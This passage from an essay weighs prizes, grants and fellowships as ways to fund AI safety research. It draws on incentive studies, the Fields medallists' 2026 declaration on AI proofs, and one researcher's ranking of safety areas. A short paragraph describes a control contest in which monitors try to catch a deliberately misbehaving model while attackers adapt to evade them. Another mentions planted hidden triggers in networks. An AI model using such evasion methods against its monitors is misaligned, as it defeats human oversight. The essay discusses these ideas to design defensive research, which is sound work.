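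Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest limiting the damage by giving easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. They add that an employer has most reason to restrict outside work when the main job is hard to measure. A research group could therefore leave contests to outsiders and ask salaried staff who work on unscored problems not to enter contests during working hours.

### Rewards and exploration

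Solving hard problems often requires trying approaches that will probably fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied how funding affects this among American biologists. It compared those backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The institute chose people instead of projects, funded them for several years at a time and tolerated early failure. The government grants had shorter review cycles and required scientists to say in advance what they would deliver.

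The institute's scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This is what one would expect if they were taking more risks. But the institute tries to pick the most promising people, so some of the gap may reflect its choice of scientists, even though the researchers adjusted for past records. The institute also gave its scientists generous budgets and great prestige.

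An experiment can avoid the problem of selection. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), people ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school and change almost everything, including the price and the colour of the lemonade, but anyone who moved was likely to lose money at first.

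| How people were paid | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, but early losses could end the game | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ended early | 65% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

People who earned a share of all the profits mostly kept adjusting the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored a lot but less carefully. 55 percent of them kept good notes, compared with 82 percent of those paid only for the last ten rounds. The three main groups had about 50 people each, so the difference between 80 and 40 percent is very unlikely to be luck, while the difference between 80 and 60 percent is less certain. Researchers in China and Singapore have registered a *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, which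 the registry lists as ongoing.

A contest that counts only the final entry resembles the most successful scheme in the experiment, since early failures don't reduce the prize, so this result isn't necessarily evidence against contests. A contest that eliminates weak entries halfway is more like the game that could end early. The main difference is that contest entrants have to support themselves while they fail, whereas people in the experiment had nothing to lose.

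A large first prize may encourage risk. Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a field experiment with a life sciences company and found that giving all the prize money to one winner produced significantly more novel work than sharing it among the best ten (*The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*, 2020). When only first place wins money, entrants have little reason to submit a safe idea that might reach the top ten but is unlikely to win.

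None of these studies tests the model of the 40 hours. The lemonade sellers had a single measure of success, and the experiment tested how widely they would search for a better score. The evidence therefore suggests that a well-designed contest can encourage exploration within a scored problem, but it doesn't show that people will keep working on problems that have no score.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

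On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people had signed it within a week.

The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably meant that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that a flood of hastily announced machine-made answers will replace this process without producing the same understanding and skills.

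In the two-task model, solving and understanding used to help each other so much that mathematicians could reward one and get both. AI has weakened the connection. After Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the medallists, compared the change to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

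Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says that some mathematicians have always sought understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He belongs to the first group and didn't want to tell its members that their attitude was wrong.

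In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the objections to become less convincing over time. Mathematicians already rely on results that no one person fully understands, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. If a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for AI, Nguyen argues, that is itself a discovery. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long hired and promoted people for producing papers. Doğan thinks the medallists missed a chance to change what their own institutions reward.

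Doğan's point is the most useful for funders because it applies to grants as well as prizes. A grant committee that counts papers is also using a score. It is too early to say how much mathematicians will learn from the AI proofs. Tao was speaking soon after the Riemann proof came out, and James Maynard, another of the 25, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

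A winning entry that no one can explain may be of very little use to a safety contest sponsor who wants a theory that researchers can extend to more powerful systems. An explanation matters less when the sponsor wants a faster program, because a program that nobody understands is still useful if it passes the tests.

### Which parts of AI safety suit prizes

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney judges the main areas of AI safety by whether a sponsor could say what it wants and recognise it with little effort. The assessment is brief and mostly one researcher's opinion, but it is specific enough to test against other contests.

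Delaney thinks the best area is compute verification, which means checking what someone is doing with their AI chips. Countries that agreed to limit AI training would need this to catch cheating. The AI Futures Project has proposed fitting data centres with devices that let them run existing models but not train new ones. A sponsor could offer a prize for a working prototype or promise to buy a certain number of devices that meet a specification.

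Security is hard to test, unlike price and speed, because a prototype can work perfectly until a government with physical access to the data centre tries to get round it. The sponsor would have to pay skilled people to attack each design, and even if they failed, that would be limited evidence that the design was secure. The line between running and training a model is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and a data centre restricted to running models could still do that part. This area suits prizes better than the others do, but someone would have to do serious engineering work before writing the rules.

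Delaney suggests a contest in AI control, which aims to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Entrants would use a weak model and limited computing to build a monitor that catches a stronger model misbehaving. Researchers would have trained the stronger model to misbehave. The rules would also have to limit false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches every attack. A bigger weakness is that a fixed attacker is easier to catch than one that adapts. The organiser could pay a second group of entrants to help the attacker evade the leading monitors, and repeat this for several rounds.

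Delaney thinks some interpretability problems suit prizes, such as finding Jane Street's hidden triggers. But the field changes quickly, and a prize for progress with a particular method could be irrelevant within a year. Delaney mentions sparse autoencoders, tools for splitting a network's activity into simpler parts, which many researchers adopted and then lost interest in. A prize for a result, such as finding a trigger, should stay relevant longer because entrants can use whatever method is current. However, planted triggers may still be easier to find than natural flaws.

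Some results in interpretability are also hard to define. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that has since closed, listed "reverse engineering 100%" of a network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, as a possible prize. Researchers haven't agreed on how to tell when someone has explained all of a network, or even half of it.

Delaney is pessimistic about prizes for alignment science and doubts that anyone could write a detailed specification for a solution to even a narrow part of the problem. Prizes without such a specification, such as a best-paper award at a conference, rely on subjective judgment and take up the time of experts who could be doing research. Past alignment prizes mostly support this view, although the Inverse Scaling Prize got useful data by requiring entrants to submit questions that a computer could mark.

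Policy comes last, because it is often harder to tell whether a policy idea is good than to think of one. This seems right for ideas, but a sponsor can sometimes pay for an outcome instead. For example, SFC offers to pay organisations that get AI laboratories to inspect each other.

### A very large alignment prize

If small prizes have produced little in alignment science, a much larger one might attract better people. In 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked into the idea of a heavily advertised contest worth tens of millions of dollars or more, up to roughly $1 billion. The hope was that leading mathematicians and computer scientists who had never considered alignment would start working on it.

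The investigation estimated how many hours of research such a prize would attract. It started from a guess that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and multiplied this by seven to cover them all. An alignment prize that did reasonably well might attract a fortieth of that total, or 175,000 hours. This would add roughly 5 percent to the approximately 3.1 million hours people had already spent on AI safety.

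| Prize | Hours attracted | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 175,000 | about $5,700 |
| $100 million | 175,000 | about $570 |
| $1 billion | 1,750,000 (a 5 percent chance of doing this well) | about $570 |

The Millennium problems are a poor basis for this estimate because they were already famous, and mathematicians would have spent most of those hours on them anyway. If the prize money accounted for a tenth of the hours, a $100 million alignment prize would cost about $5,700 an hour. But the sponsor pays only if someone wins. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected cost falls back to $570 an hour.

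Paying salaries looks cheaper than offering a $100 million prize. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the same money would pay for 500 years of full-time work, or about a million hours. The prize makes sense only if it reaches people who wouldn't take such a job, or if contestants' hours are worth several times as much as those of salaried researchers.

The investigation took about 16 hours, and its author was only "mildly excited" by the idea. The main obstacle was that nobody had a question worth a billion dollars. A bad question could send a lot of talented people in the wrong direction, or get them interested in making AI more capable. The investigation also quotes a suggestion that several $10 million contests, each aimed at a different kind of researcher, might do better than one worth $100 million.

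Delaney considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment. A panel of safety researchers with different views would have to agree, with high confidence, that someone had done it. Relying on the panel's judgment avoids the need for a technical specification, but it gives entrants very little idea of what would satisfy the panel. Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, and thinks one big prize at the end is a bad way to reward them. Teams would also have a reason to hide useful partial results from each other.

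One argument for promising money later is that the funder can invest it in the meantime. Delaney thinks this could more than double the value of a gift if returns are high. A reader replied that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone expects money to double in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today.

### Turning a vague problem into a scored one

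The Alignment Research Center is more optimistic than Delaney about narrow parts of alignment. When it announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, it said that it now looked possible to make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means making changes and keeping those that improve a number. The Center said its earlier prizes had been either more educational or less central to its research.

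But the Center had to do a lot of research before it had a number for contestants to improve. It published the theory behind the contest in 2022, and the contest opened in 2026. If three people had worked on the theory for those four years at $150,000 a year each, the work would have cost $1.8 million, more than ten times the prize money. The contest also covered only the first step of the Center's plan, random networks.

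In alignment, finding the right score is often much of the research. Entrants can't easily do this for the organiser, because they need to know the target before they start. One lesson from the Center for AI Safety's earlier prizes, according to Rethink Priorities, is that people are more willing to enter when a topic is part of mainstream research. It may therefore be best to offer a large prize for a problem only after a well-known paper has defined it.

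This isn't true of every problem. Jane Street needed a lot of computing to plant its triggers, but the idea of the contest was simple. An organiser can also improve a scoring method by letting people attack it. The Center, for example, changed its networks after sampling did unexpectedly well. Each round of a cheap contest can reveal a fault in the rules before anyone offers a large prize.

Anyone can use a published problem, so prize sponsors have little reason to pay for this preparation if they can wait for someone else to do it. In practice the money has to come from grants or an organisation's general budget. Rethink Priorities suggested funding a small team to compare research plans and look for questions that outsiders could work on. It cited an estimate that between zero and five people were then making such comparisons. A prize could reward good problem definitions, and SafeBench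 came close to this by rewarding new safety tests. But a test's faults tend to appear when many people try to beat it, and the judges had to assess the tests before that had happened.

### Paying for work that has no score

Grants can pay for work that no contest would reward, but they don't always. An annual grant that depends on publishing three papers discourages a researcher from taking on hard problems, much as a leaderboard does. The evidence from biology favours longer fellowships that let people change direction and continue after a failure. But that evidence comes from established scientists with good records, and AI safety is a young field where many promising people have no record yet.

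A recognition prize can reward unscored work without defining it in advance, because the judges wait to see what proved useful. One reader of Delaney's article proposed a $1 billion version for "making things go well". From 2028, juries would award $10 million prizes to whoever had done the most good in a given earlier year. The prizes would cover ten years, starting with 2027, and ten successive juries would judge each year, for a total of 100 awards. Later juries could correct earlier juries' mistakes, so a project that looked impressive at first but turned out not to be useful would stop winning.

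The reader admitted that everything would depend on choosing the juries and getting them to explain what they valued. Otherwise, researchers would have to guess, or try to impress the likely jurors. The money would also arrive too late to pay researchers' rent while they did the work. A fellowship could cover that period, and the prospect of recognition years later might give fellows a reason to choose important problems over ones that produce quick papers.

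Funders still have to choose the fellows. If they relied on contest results, which are tempting evidence because they are public and easy to compare, they would select people who are good at problems with a score. They would also give everyone hoping for a fellowship another reason to work on those problems.
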